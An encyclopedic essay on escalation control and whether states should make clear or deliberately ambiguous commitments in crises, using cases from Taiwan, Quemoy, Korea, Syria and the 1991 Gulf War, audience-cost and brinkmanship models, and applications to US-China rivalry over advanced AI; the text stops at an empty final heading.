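# Ambiguous commitments and escalation control in crises over emerging military technology, including advanced AI

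## What states try to control in a crisis, and the means they have

In a confrontation, states practice escalation control when they try to get their way with a rival without starting an unwanted war or widening one they are already in. A government can make a clear threat, keep it deliberately vague, prepare plans and private channels before a crisis, or reassure the rival that it will be safe if it holds back. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War for nuclear weapons. Governments now face a similar problem with advanced artificial intelligence, which has civilian uses, improves gradually and is hard to inspect.

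American policy on Taiwan is an ordinary example of the problem. China claims the self-governing island, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Xi Jinping asked President Donald Trump whether the United States would defend it against a Chinese attack. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*, Trump told reporters that he had answered, "I don't talk about that." Mediaite's *Trump Plays Coy When Asked About US Policy on Taiwan* gives a fuller version, in which he added that he was the only person who knew the answer. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that policy had not changed. Under the traditional policy, called strategic ambiguity, Washington does not commit itself to specific actions. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper's *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan* recounts how presidents have strayed from it in both directions. Joe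 Biden said publicly that his administration would defend the island, and Trump has called it a good bargaining chip with Beijing. In November, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which still does not answer what Xi asked in May. Saying yes would tie the United States to a possible war with a nuclear power, and saying no might invite the attack. Refusing to answer avoids both but leaves Xi to guess, possibly wrongly, what the United States would do.

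### The basic terms

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act, either by threatening harm in return (punishment) or by making the act likely to fail (denial). Compellence means using a threat to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who chose the term "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver, who has to decide whether to crash. To make a parked car move, a driver has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a collision. A state that wants to deter can therefore set up its threat and wait, indefinitely if necessary, but one that wants to compel has to start something, such as a blockade. It also has to set a deadline, make clear how much it wants, and convince the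 rival that the pressure will end if the rival complies.

Schelling considered a threat to stop an activity already under way closer to compellence than to deterrence. He thought even "stop it altogether" was an unclear demand for some activities, such as support for insurgents, because outsiders can hardly observe such activity or tell who is behind it. Companies in the United States and China are already building more powerful AI systems, so a threat meant to halt that work would be mostly compellence, even if the government making it preferred to call it deterrence.

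A commitment is a promise or threat about future action, and it is credible if others expect the state to carry it out. That expectation does not depend only on formal agreements. Schelling described a commitment as more a prediction than a policy, citing India as an example. India had almost no formal claim on American help before its 1962 border war with China, but he concluded that once the fighting began, the United States might be nearly as committed to India as if the two had signed a treaty.

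A red line is an act or level of capability that a state says will trigger its response. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, uses the broader word "threshold" and stresses that thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved. Some, like the first use of a nuclear weapon, are obvious to both sides. Others matter greatly to one side but go unnoticed by the other. A state can declare a threshold to make its rival aware of it. The United States did this in the first Gulf War when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, which also implied that it would punish him if he did.

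Escalation is an increase in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A state can therefore escalate without knowing it. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls this inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a threshold. In deliberate escalation, a state intentionally steps up a conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. Accidental escalation results from mistakes, such as a pilot bombing the wrong target or a unit straying over a border, and from commanders failing to control their own forces.

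Strategists often depict escalation as a ladder, with peace at the bottom and all-out nuclear war at the top. The RAND study objects that this image leaves out unintended escalation, since nobody climbs a ladder by accident. It recommends threats and visible defences to discourage deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds to reduce inadvertent escalation, and training and firm rules for the use of force to reduce accidents. These remedies can conflict. A state that keeps its thresholds vague may make a cautious rival stay well back, but the vagueness also makes a less cautious rival more likely to cross one by mistake.

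The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Accidents can still escalate a crisis, but the rarity of such wars means that the danger lies mostly in what leaders choose to do after an accident, and that their fears and prior promises matter at least as much as the accident itself.

### Five things a state can leave unclear

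Deliberate ambiguity means leaving unclear, on purpose, whether, when or how a state will respond, or what it possesses. The term lumps together practices that work in different ways, and a good argument for one of them can be a poor argument for another. A state can be unclear about:

- Whether it will respond at all. Trump's reply to Xi is the plainest recent case.
- How it will respond. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed that the United States should not let an enemy know in advance when, where or how it would react to aggression. The enemy was to expect a reaction and be unable to price it.
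- What would trigger the response. Quemoy is a small island off the Chinese mainland that Taiwan's government held throughout the crises of the 1950s. American help in defending it depended on whether a Communist attack there was the prelude to an attack on Taiwan itself, and both sides had to judge what would count as a prelude.
- What it possesses. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin. Schelling supposed that Khrushchev may not yet have had any missiles to launch at Washington.
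- How far it controls events. Khrushchev's actual phrase was that the rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word in chorus. Harriman had no way to know whether a person would still be deciding by then.

According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet-era system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.

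A government can be exact about one of the five parts of a commitment and vague about the rest. During the Cold War, West Berlin had clear boundaries and Western troops inside them, so it was clear what the West had promised to defend. But its response to an attack was uncertain. It might hold the city, try to retake it, or strike elsewhere, and Schelling thought events would get out of hand somewhere along the way. Anyone who asks whether "ambiguity" kept the peace in Berlin therefore has to specify which part of the commitment they mean.

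Governments are also unclear when they have not decided what they would do. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that after decades of study, American analysts still could not predict with certainty how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites, and that its leaders often could not know either until it happened. Indecision and deliberate ambiguity look the same from outside, but the difference matters to a rival because a state with a secret plan will probably follow it, while an undecided one may improvise under pressure. It also matters to historians, because a government that improvised successfully has good reason to claim afterwards that its silence was deliberate.

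### Why a believable threat is hard to take back

A threat deters only if the rival believes it. Most of what makes a threat believable also makes it harder to abandon, such as a public promise, troops stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, or a leader's reputation staked on the outcome. If a state leaves itself an easy way to back down, the rival can see it too and will expect the state to use it.

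Quemoy shows how a state can lose control of its own commitment. As Schelling tells it, the United States had no real wish to run risks for the island and might have preferred to see it fall in 1949, before anyone cared about it. By 1958 Dulles was saying that America could not give it up under duress, because its whole standing with Communist China had become involved. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek then moved so many of his best troops there that evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. This strengthened deterrence, but it also meant that an ally had largely decided for Washington whether to defend an island of little value in itself.

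Approaches to crisis differ largely in how they handle the conflict between making a commitment believable and keeping the freedom to choose a response. Advocates of clear commitments accept less freedom in order to be believed. Brinkmanship means pressuring a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Instead of promising to fight, a state creates a chance that fighting will start anyway. A contingency plan sets out possible responses before a crisis, with the conditions for using each. It lets a government decide privately what it would do without publicly committing to it. This preserves the government's freedom, but a rival who doesn't know about the plan has no reason to fear it.

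### What changes when the capability is advanced AI

"Advanced AI" covers both military tools and general-purpose systems. Armed forces use AI tools to sort early-warning data, recognise targets or advise commanders, for instance, which raises the worry that leaders may lose control of a crisis. General-purpose systems, which companies may build for paying customers, raise a different worry because their development may itself shift power between states. At the extreme, some strategists fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal published in March 2025, would have rivals deter bids for such dominance by threatening sabotage.

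Three properties of AI make both kinds hard to fit into the older theory. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. It is a non-binary capability, meaning that states have more or less of it, with no natural threshold between having it and lacking it. It is also hard to verify, meaning that other states can only weakly check a government's claims about it through inspection, sensors and intelligence. The table shows what is new about AI by comparing it with other technologies that share some of these properties. The "frontier model" in the last row is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time.

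| | Civilian use | Comes by degrees? | Can a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Almost none | No: the device produces a nuclear explosion or fails to | Usually: the blast shakes the ground and can leave radioactive traces |
| Hypersonic missile | Little for the weapon, some for its materials and engines | Partly: speed, range and accuracy improve over years, but a flight test has a date | Partly: sensors can track a flight, but the warhead and accuracy are harder to judge |
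| Cyber tool | Often: defenders use similar code to test their own networks | Mostly: it works on some targets and not others, and may fail once a defender repairs the flaw | Hardly: showing it to a rival helps the rival to block it |
| Frontier AI model | Extensive: the same model can serve a hospital, a programmer and an army | Yes: each version improves, and unevenly from task to task | Hardly: outsiders can see large data centres, but not what the models inside can do |

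The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, is the usual benchmark for verification. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even so, according to the Modern War Institute's analysis, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence. AI is expected, by the same analysis, to offer no comparable means of detection. Washington was surprised by how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its models, even though the company published its work. Both governments would probably recognize a superintelligence, a system better than humans in every intellectual field, slowly and amid argument, with no single day when both knew it existed.

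The comparison somewhat overstates how clear progress toward nuclear weapons is, because a nuclear test is the one clear event in a long and ambiguous process. Uranium enrichment is also dual-use and a matter of degree, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or, run for longer, bomb material. But inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage. Rival governments agree on no equivalent figure for AI, and test scores on particular tasks do not provide one.

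Cyber tools come closest to AI models on all three counts, so AI is not the first technology to cause this kind of trouble. But a frontier model has a broader range of uses. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026) reported that people across industry and government had come to see Mythos, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Limiting such a model also limits commerce. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap, and at talks in Switzerland in 2024 they had turned the conversation to American export controls.

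The Modern War Institute's analysis cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them first. If he is right, a rival's new AI model is less of an emergency than a new bomb, and governments have more time to respond than their statements suggest. His argument applies less well to a model that can break into computer networks on the day of its release.

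Even a simple-sounding promise about military AI can be read more or less strictly. The Los Angeles Times reported that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute describes American and Chinese pledges more loosely, as commitments to keep tight human control over nuclear decisions. If an AI program sorts satellite warnings, a human still decides whether to launch, but the program affects what that person believes. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has, by one estimate, more than 250 component systems with varying levels of automation, and Herbert Lin of Stanford University notes that it is often unclear whether phrases like "humans in the loop" cover the assessment of early warning.

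In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also plan a channel for dangerous AI incidents but have not yet agreed on what would count as one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. When a hospital network goes down, a government may not be able to tell at first whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

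## The case for clear commitments

An advocate of clear commitments would have told Trump to answer Xi's question about Taiwan. In this view, wars often start because one government misjudges what another will fight for. The second government can prevent the mistake by saying what it will fight for and by making sure that backing down would badly hurt it. The popular version, from the Hoover Institution's educational website PolicyEd, is that a state should tell adversaries what it will and will not accept and how it will punish violations. PolicyEd adds that a state should never make an empty threat, because enemies would learn that aggression works and allies would lose trust in the state.

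The scholarly case for clear commitments starts from a puzzle in the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could settle on roughly those terms without fighting. One of his explanations for why they often fail to do so is that each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. A government that would fight has trouble proving it, because a government that is bluffing can make the same statements.

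### Gaining by giving up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can get more by having fewer choices. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who would accept $16,000, each knowing the other's limit. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now lose him money, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and forfeit $5,000. Once the seller sees the bet, the best price he can get from the buyer is $16,000.

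A military crisis can resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, only the other can prevent the crash. If both do this, neither can swerve. The tactic also fails if the other driver doesn't see it.

Leaders can make a threat more credible by staking their political future on it. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political damage from making a public threat and then retreating, and these grow as the confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps escalating therefore shows the rival that he is probably willing to fight. Escalating may also make him willing, because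 after enough public threats, retreat can become worse for him than war. Fearon suggested that democracies would be better at signalling their willingness to fight in this way, since voters can remove a leader.

### When a threat is believable

Suppose a state has threatened war and its rival has defied it. Let V be the value of what is at stake, p the state's chance of winning, c the cost of the war and a the audience cost. Count conceding without ever having made a threat as zero. Fighting is then worth pV − c on average, and backing down is worth −a, so the state fights if:

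pV − c > −a

If p = 0.6, V = 50 and c = 40, war is worth 0.6 × 50 − 40 = −10. With an audience cost of 5, the state backs down, because it would rather lose 5 than 10. If the leader raises the audience cost to 15, the state fights, because retreat is now worse than war, even though the value of war hasn't changed.

A government might accept the risk because, with the same numbers, it gets the whole stake of 50 if the rival gives way. If the chance of that is q and the audience cost is 15, the threat has an expected value of 50q − 10(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above one in six. A state could therefore rationally bind itself to a war it does not want, even if it thinks the rival will probably refuse. The rival can make the same calculation and bind itself too.

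All of this depends on the rival knowing roughly how large the audience cost, a, is. If a is 15 but the rival thinks it is 5, the rival will wrongly expect a retreat and the two sides will end up at war, the kind of mistake the commitment was meant to prevent.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can attach costs to a threat. He can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through, such as making a public promise that voters will hold against him. He can also sink costs by spending resources up front, for instance to mobilise troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens. Researchers have since applied this distinction to promises about AI.

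A purely sunk cost cannot change a state's decision to fight, because it lowers the payoffs from fighting and from backing down by the same amount. It is only evidence that the government cares about the stake, since a government that cared little would not have spent the money. A commitment that ties the government's hands also changes what the government will want to do later.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing by it if the rival gives way, but if the rival does not, he has to fight over something he might otherwise have conceded. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal.

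Real military moves fall into more than one category. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev pointed out that mobilisation costs money regardless of the outcome but also raises the chance of winning. In the example above, a state with an audience cost of only 5 would fight if mobilisation raised p above 0.7. He also found that bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects, so a rival watching troops assemble cannot be sure that they will fight.

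### Do voters punish empty threats?

Michael Tomz (2007) tested the first step in the argument with survey experiments in the United States. He described a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some respondents read that the president had said America would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. When asked why, respondents tended to mention his inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

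This shows that a can be greater than zero, but that is not enough to make a threat credible. Leaders also lose political support by going to war. If that loss is w, the state fights only if pV − c − w > −a. In the example, a leader with an audience cost of 15 would back down after all if going to war reduced his popularity by another 8. Trager and Vavreck raised this problem in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

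Tomz's comparison also changes two things at once. The president who makes an empty threat has broken his word, but he has also threatened force, which some voters dislike in itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), as described in the university course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, called such treatments "double-barreled". Some of the measured penalty may therefore be for belligerence, which would give a leader a reason to avoid threats altogether.

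Surveys also draw respondents' attention to the broken promise, which real news coverage may not do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the effect in crises after 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They deliberately chose cases that should have favoured Fearon's theory but found hardly any evidence for it. Leaders seldom made unambiguous threats, because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier statement, and their concern for national honour did not depend on whether anyone had made a threat. The threatened governments did not seem to reason about audience costs either.

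Their clearest case is Suez. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. At the end of October, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then accepted a ceasefire on 6 November under American financial pressure. If voters punish leaders for failing to carry out an ultimatum, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, should have lost support. But when the military action began, 37 per cent of Britons approved of it and 44 per cent thought it wrong, and a few days after the ceasefire 53 per cent agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

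Nasser concluded the opposite of what audience cost theory predicts. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, he saw films of a mass anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and cancelled plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Eden's accountability to the public had made his threat less believable. Suez is a slightly odd test, since Eden did use force and British voters could blame Washington for stopping him. But Snyder and Borghard found no one in Britain claiming that the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the ultimatum.

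Jimmy Carter did suffer politically after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979. He threatened force, ordered a rescue that failed and lost the 1980 election. But 58 per cent of Americans already wanted stronger measures by January 1980, about three months before he threatened military action to free the hostages. It is hard to tell how much voters punished him for an empty threat and how much for a policy they had long thought too weak.

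The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached a similar conclusion after studying about a dozen great-power crises between 1875 and 1962 that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders generally do not try to create audience costs, that their opponents pay little attention when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. In 1911, for example, the British minister David Lloyd George publicly warned Germany during a dispute over Morocco. Trachtenberg thought the speech mattered because it showed Berlin that Britain was willing to fight, and he did not think British leaders were trying to make it harder for themselves to back down.

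Defenders of audience costs theory doubt that archives could settle the matter. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, noted that a leader who wants the public to bind him has good reason not to write this down, since a public that learned of the plan might not punish him for backing down. They were not convinced by the theory either, and suspected that voters often know too little about a crisis to punish anyone. Critics had found that leaders take care to avoid clear public threats. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, read this as support for the theory, since such leaders presumably fear the consequences of abandoning a threat.

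Slantchev also pointed to the 1962 war between India and China, which Trachtenberg had left out. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had kept his border negotiations with China secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused to make concessions and tried to push back the stronger Chinese side. On Slantchev's reading, China attacked because it concluded that Nehru could no longer compromise. The case is probably the best historical evidence that publicity can tie a leader's hands, but it is also a problem for anyone recommending the tactic, because on this reading China understood the commitment and went to war over it.

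A statistical study by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, found more favourable evidence. They inferred each country's audience costs from the pattern of its disputes. They estimated that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it expects to win them, but that higher audience costs everywhere would lead to more peace, because they also discourage opponents from starting disputes. Voters also seemed to give leaders more leeway against long-standing rivals. Democracies with such rivals had average audience costs similar to those of autocracies with legal rules for removing their leaders, such as China. If so, this mechanism would help an American president least in a confrontation with Beijing.

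The evidence suggests that audience costs exist but are weaker and harder to use than Fearon first proposed. A state can still make its interests clear without relying on voters to punish its leader, but two American episodes show how difficult even that can be.

### Acheson's defence perimeter

In a speech at the National Press Club on 12 January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. South Korea and Taiwan lay outside it. Acheson said that countries beyond the line would have to rely first on their own resistance and then on the United Nations. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and within days President Harry Truman sent American forces to fight.

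Advocates of clear commitments see this as a textbook failure because the United States told its enemies that it would not automatically defend South Korea and then defended it. Republicans made the same charge at the time. The timing also suggests that the speech may have influenced Joseph Stalin. The North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, had been asking him for permission to invade since 1949, and less than three weeks after the speech, Stalin signalled that he was ready to help.

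Soviet documents opened in the 1990s weakened the charge. Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, including the communist victory in China and the first Soviet nuclear test. The historian James Matray re-examined the speech in light of these documents and concluded that it had little if any effect on communist planning and that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. General Douglas MacArthur had already publicly described much the same perimeter in March 1949. American combat troops had left Korea by that summer, and Stalin could learn more from their withdrawal than from the speech.

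A clearer speech might not have helped. In January 1950 the American government had no plan to fight for South Korea, so an honest statement would have encouraged Stalin at least as much. Advocates of clear commitments assume that a government knows what it will fight for, but Truman decided to defend South Korea only after the invasion.

The episode also shows that a state can break a promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues (2015) argued in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if voters punish inconsistency as such, they should punish this too. In their survey experiment, respondents penalised a president who promised to stay out and then went in, but less than one who threatened to go in and then stayed out. A rival should therefore be slow to assume that any list of commitments is complete.

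### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. He replied that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus. This made it fairly clear what kind of activity would cross the line, but not how much, and he did not say what he would do in response. Uncertainty about quantity is a much worse problem when the capability itself grows by degrees.

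By June 2013 the Obama administration had concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and it promised more support to the rebels. On 21 August a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, which it looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning them and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the United States never carried out the strike.

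Above the Law's *On US Presidents and Empty Threats* (2025) sides with Obama's critics, arguing that a president who threatens retaliation should carry it out "in precisely the way he threatened". But Obama had not threatened any particular retaliation, so it is not obvious what keeping his word required. The threat of a strike had already failed as deterrence, but it partly succeeded as compellence, since Syria gave up some, though not all, of its chemical weapons. A short bombing campaign probably would not have achieved this, because bombing chemical stockpiles is dangerous and tends to miss some of them.

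At home, the case looks more like Suez than like Tomz's experiment. In a Pew survey taken just before the Russian proposal, 63 per cent of Americans opposed air strikes and 28 per cent supported them. Republicans criticised Obama for years for bluffing, including Trump, who had publicly urged him not to attack. A leader with critics like these can expect blame whatever he decides, so it is difficult for a foreign government to judge how much retreat would hurt him politically.

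The damage to American credibility abroad is harder to measure. Russia seized Crimea about six months later, and many of Obama's critics blamed his retreat in Syria. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how governments judged their opponents in crises from the 1930s to the 1960s. He concluded that they look mainly at an opponent's present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. Russia cared far more about Crimea than the United States did and already had troops there, so on this view Putin had reason to expect little American resistance whatever Obama did in Syria. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) compared many disputes and found, contrary to Press, that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their result makes some damage to American credibility plausible, but an average over many disputes cannot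 show whether the retreat in Syria led to the seizure of Crimea.

Enforcing the line did not end chemical attacks either. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the United States believed the Syrian aircraft had flown from. A year later, a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

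## The case for deliberate ambiguity

Obama would probably have had an easier time over Syria if he had never mentioned a red line. A president who names an act he will not tolerate has to respond to it or explain why he didn't. He also implies that he may tolerate acts he didn't name, and Acheson's critics accused him of giving that impression about an attack on South Korea. Advocates of deliberate ambiguity prefer to leave the limit unstated, because a rival who doesn't know where it lies cannot knowingly stop just short of it. Some strategists favour a vague public posture on AI partly for this reason.

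Vagueness also leaves both sides a way out. A government that has said little can decide what to do later, when it knows what its rival did, which allies will help and how destructive a war would be. The rival may prefer to fight rather than be seen giving in to a public ultimatum, but if nobody has issued one, it can present its restraint as its own choice.

Finally, ambiguity can help restrain allies. A firm promise to defend an ally may make the ally reckless, as Washington feared with Chiang Kai-shek. A vague commitment can make an enemy fear intervention without letting the ally count on it.

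The usual objection is that a threat with a way out is hard to believe.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling took this objection seriously. In *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he criticised the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing". If Washington said that it might or might not retaliate for an invasion, depending on how it felt at the time, Soviet leaders would have to guess at American motives. They might well conclude, correctly, that Washington would probably prefer not to retaliate, especially if they took territory a little at a time.

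The situation is different if Washington cannot be sure of staying out. Schelling's example was a government that gets its troops so entangled in or near a neutral country that it doesn't know whether it could avoid a fight. The rival then has to worry about events as well as intentions. Brinkmanship works this way. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than a cliff edge where a person can simply decide not to jump. On the slope, he may fall despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him.

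A little algebra shows why a risk can be believable when a certainty is not. Let W be the value of winning a crisis, C the value of conceding and D the value of disaster. If a state holds on at a risk p of disaster, and wins if disaster does not happen, its average payoff is (1 − p)W + pD. It will hold on as long as this is at least as good as conceding:

(1 − p)W + pD ≥ C

Solving for p gives the largest risk it will accept:

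p* = (W − C)/(W − D)

With W = 10, C = 0 and D = −90, p* is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Nobody would believe this state if it threatened certain disaster, since it would be choosing −90 over 0. But a 5 per cent risk is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than conceding. If conceding became more painful, so that C fell to −20, the state would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. If C stayed at 0 but disaster were worth −990, it would accept a risk of at most 1 per cent.

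The state must give up some control over the risk, or the rival will expect it to stop short of disaster, but it must keep enough to end the danger once the rival complies. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any given day and that nobody could switch off until the rival gave way. He pointed out that the daily chance has to be small, because the box could go off before the rival has time to comply.

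Leaders also have to know roughly how large the risk is. Suppose the state in the example thinks it is running a 1 per cent risk each week. It could plan to hold out for ten weeks, because the total risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If the true weekly risk is 5 per cent, ten weeks carry a risk of about 40 per cent. Holding out would then be worth −30 on average, even if the rival were certain to give way at the end. In a real crisis, a government has to estimate the risk, and it has little experience to draw on when the technology is new.

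Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve, p*, as the greatest risk it is willing to run, and treats brinkmanship as an auction in which the two sides bid with risk. The side willing to bear more risk wins, but both sides run the level of risk reached when the loser quits. States should therefore bid well below their limits, since holding out a little longer makes the rival only somewhat more likely to give way. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

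His model also contains an argument against ambiguity. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, the weaker one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more determined. A government that hides how much it cares about a stake adds to this uncertainty, so it may avoid an embarrassing commitment but face crises more often.

Reiter (2025), in *Brinkmanship*, doubts that states use the tactic at all. He argues that they try to keep control of the choice between war and peace, and that they did so in the Berlin, Taiwan Strait and Cuban crises. He finds that in the few cases of inadvertent escalation to war since 1945, no state was deliberately creating the risk to make a commitment believable.

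The rarity of such wars is weaker evidence than it looks. If states had run a 1.5 per cent risk of war in each of ten separate crises, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of no war. Leaders' intentions in the crises are better evidence, but historians disagree about them. Powell cites Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban crisis thought nuclear war could start without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of this and used it to put pressure on Moscow. Leaders can use a risk this way while also working hard to keep it small. They seem rarely to give up control deliberately, but they do exploit dangers they have not fully eliminated.

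### The warning to Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By January 1991, an American-led coalition was about to drive the Iraqi army out, and American leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical or biological weapons. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, reconstructs what those leaders threatened and what they had privately decided.

In a letter addressed to Saddam on 9 January, President George H. W. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, or terrorism against the coalition. Americans would demand "the strongest possible response", and Iraq would pay "a terrible price". Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that day. Baker warned that if Iraq used such weapons, Americans would demand vengeance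 and had the means to exact it. He never mentioned nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them. He was much clearer that the coalition would punish Iraq by removing its regime, in addition to liberating Kuwait.

At Camp David in December, Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later explained that it was bad practice to threaten something they did not intend to do, but that they saw no point in undermining whatever deterrence the uncertainty provided. When reporters asked Bush in February about a chemical attack, he said Saddam should think very carefully and added that he would leave this "to a very fuzzy interpretation".

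Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. General Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence, later said that advisers had told Saddam the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. Other Iraqi officials gave United Nations inspectors a similar account in 1995. Many American officials concluded that the vague threat had worked. Baker's name for the policy, "calculated ambiguity", became the usual term for the American approach to chemical and biological attacks.

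Sagan gives three reasons to doubt the Iraqi accounts. By 1995 Saddam could gain sympathy by presenting himself as the victim of nuclear threats. The story also helped him at home, where saving Iraqis from a nuclear holocaust looked better than fearing for his own position. And Bush's letter warned against three acts, two of which Iraq carried out anyway when Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets and his forces set fire to oil fields across Kuwait.

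The threat to remove the regime was unambiguous, and it may have mattered more than the nuclear hint. Saddam may also have been saving the weapons mainly as his own deterrent. Evidence that emerged after the war suggests that he had given officers in a special unit advance authority to use them, but only if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. If so, he might have held them back even if Baker had said nothing. The war is therefore weak evidence that nuclear ambiguity deters, but it does show that a president can keep a threat vague in public after privately deciding not to carry it out.

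### The commitment trap

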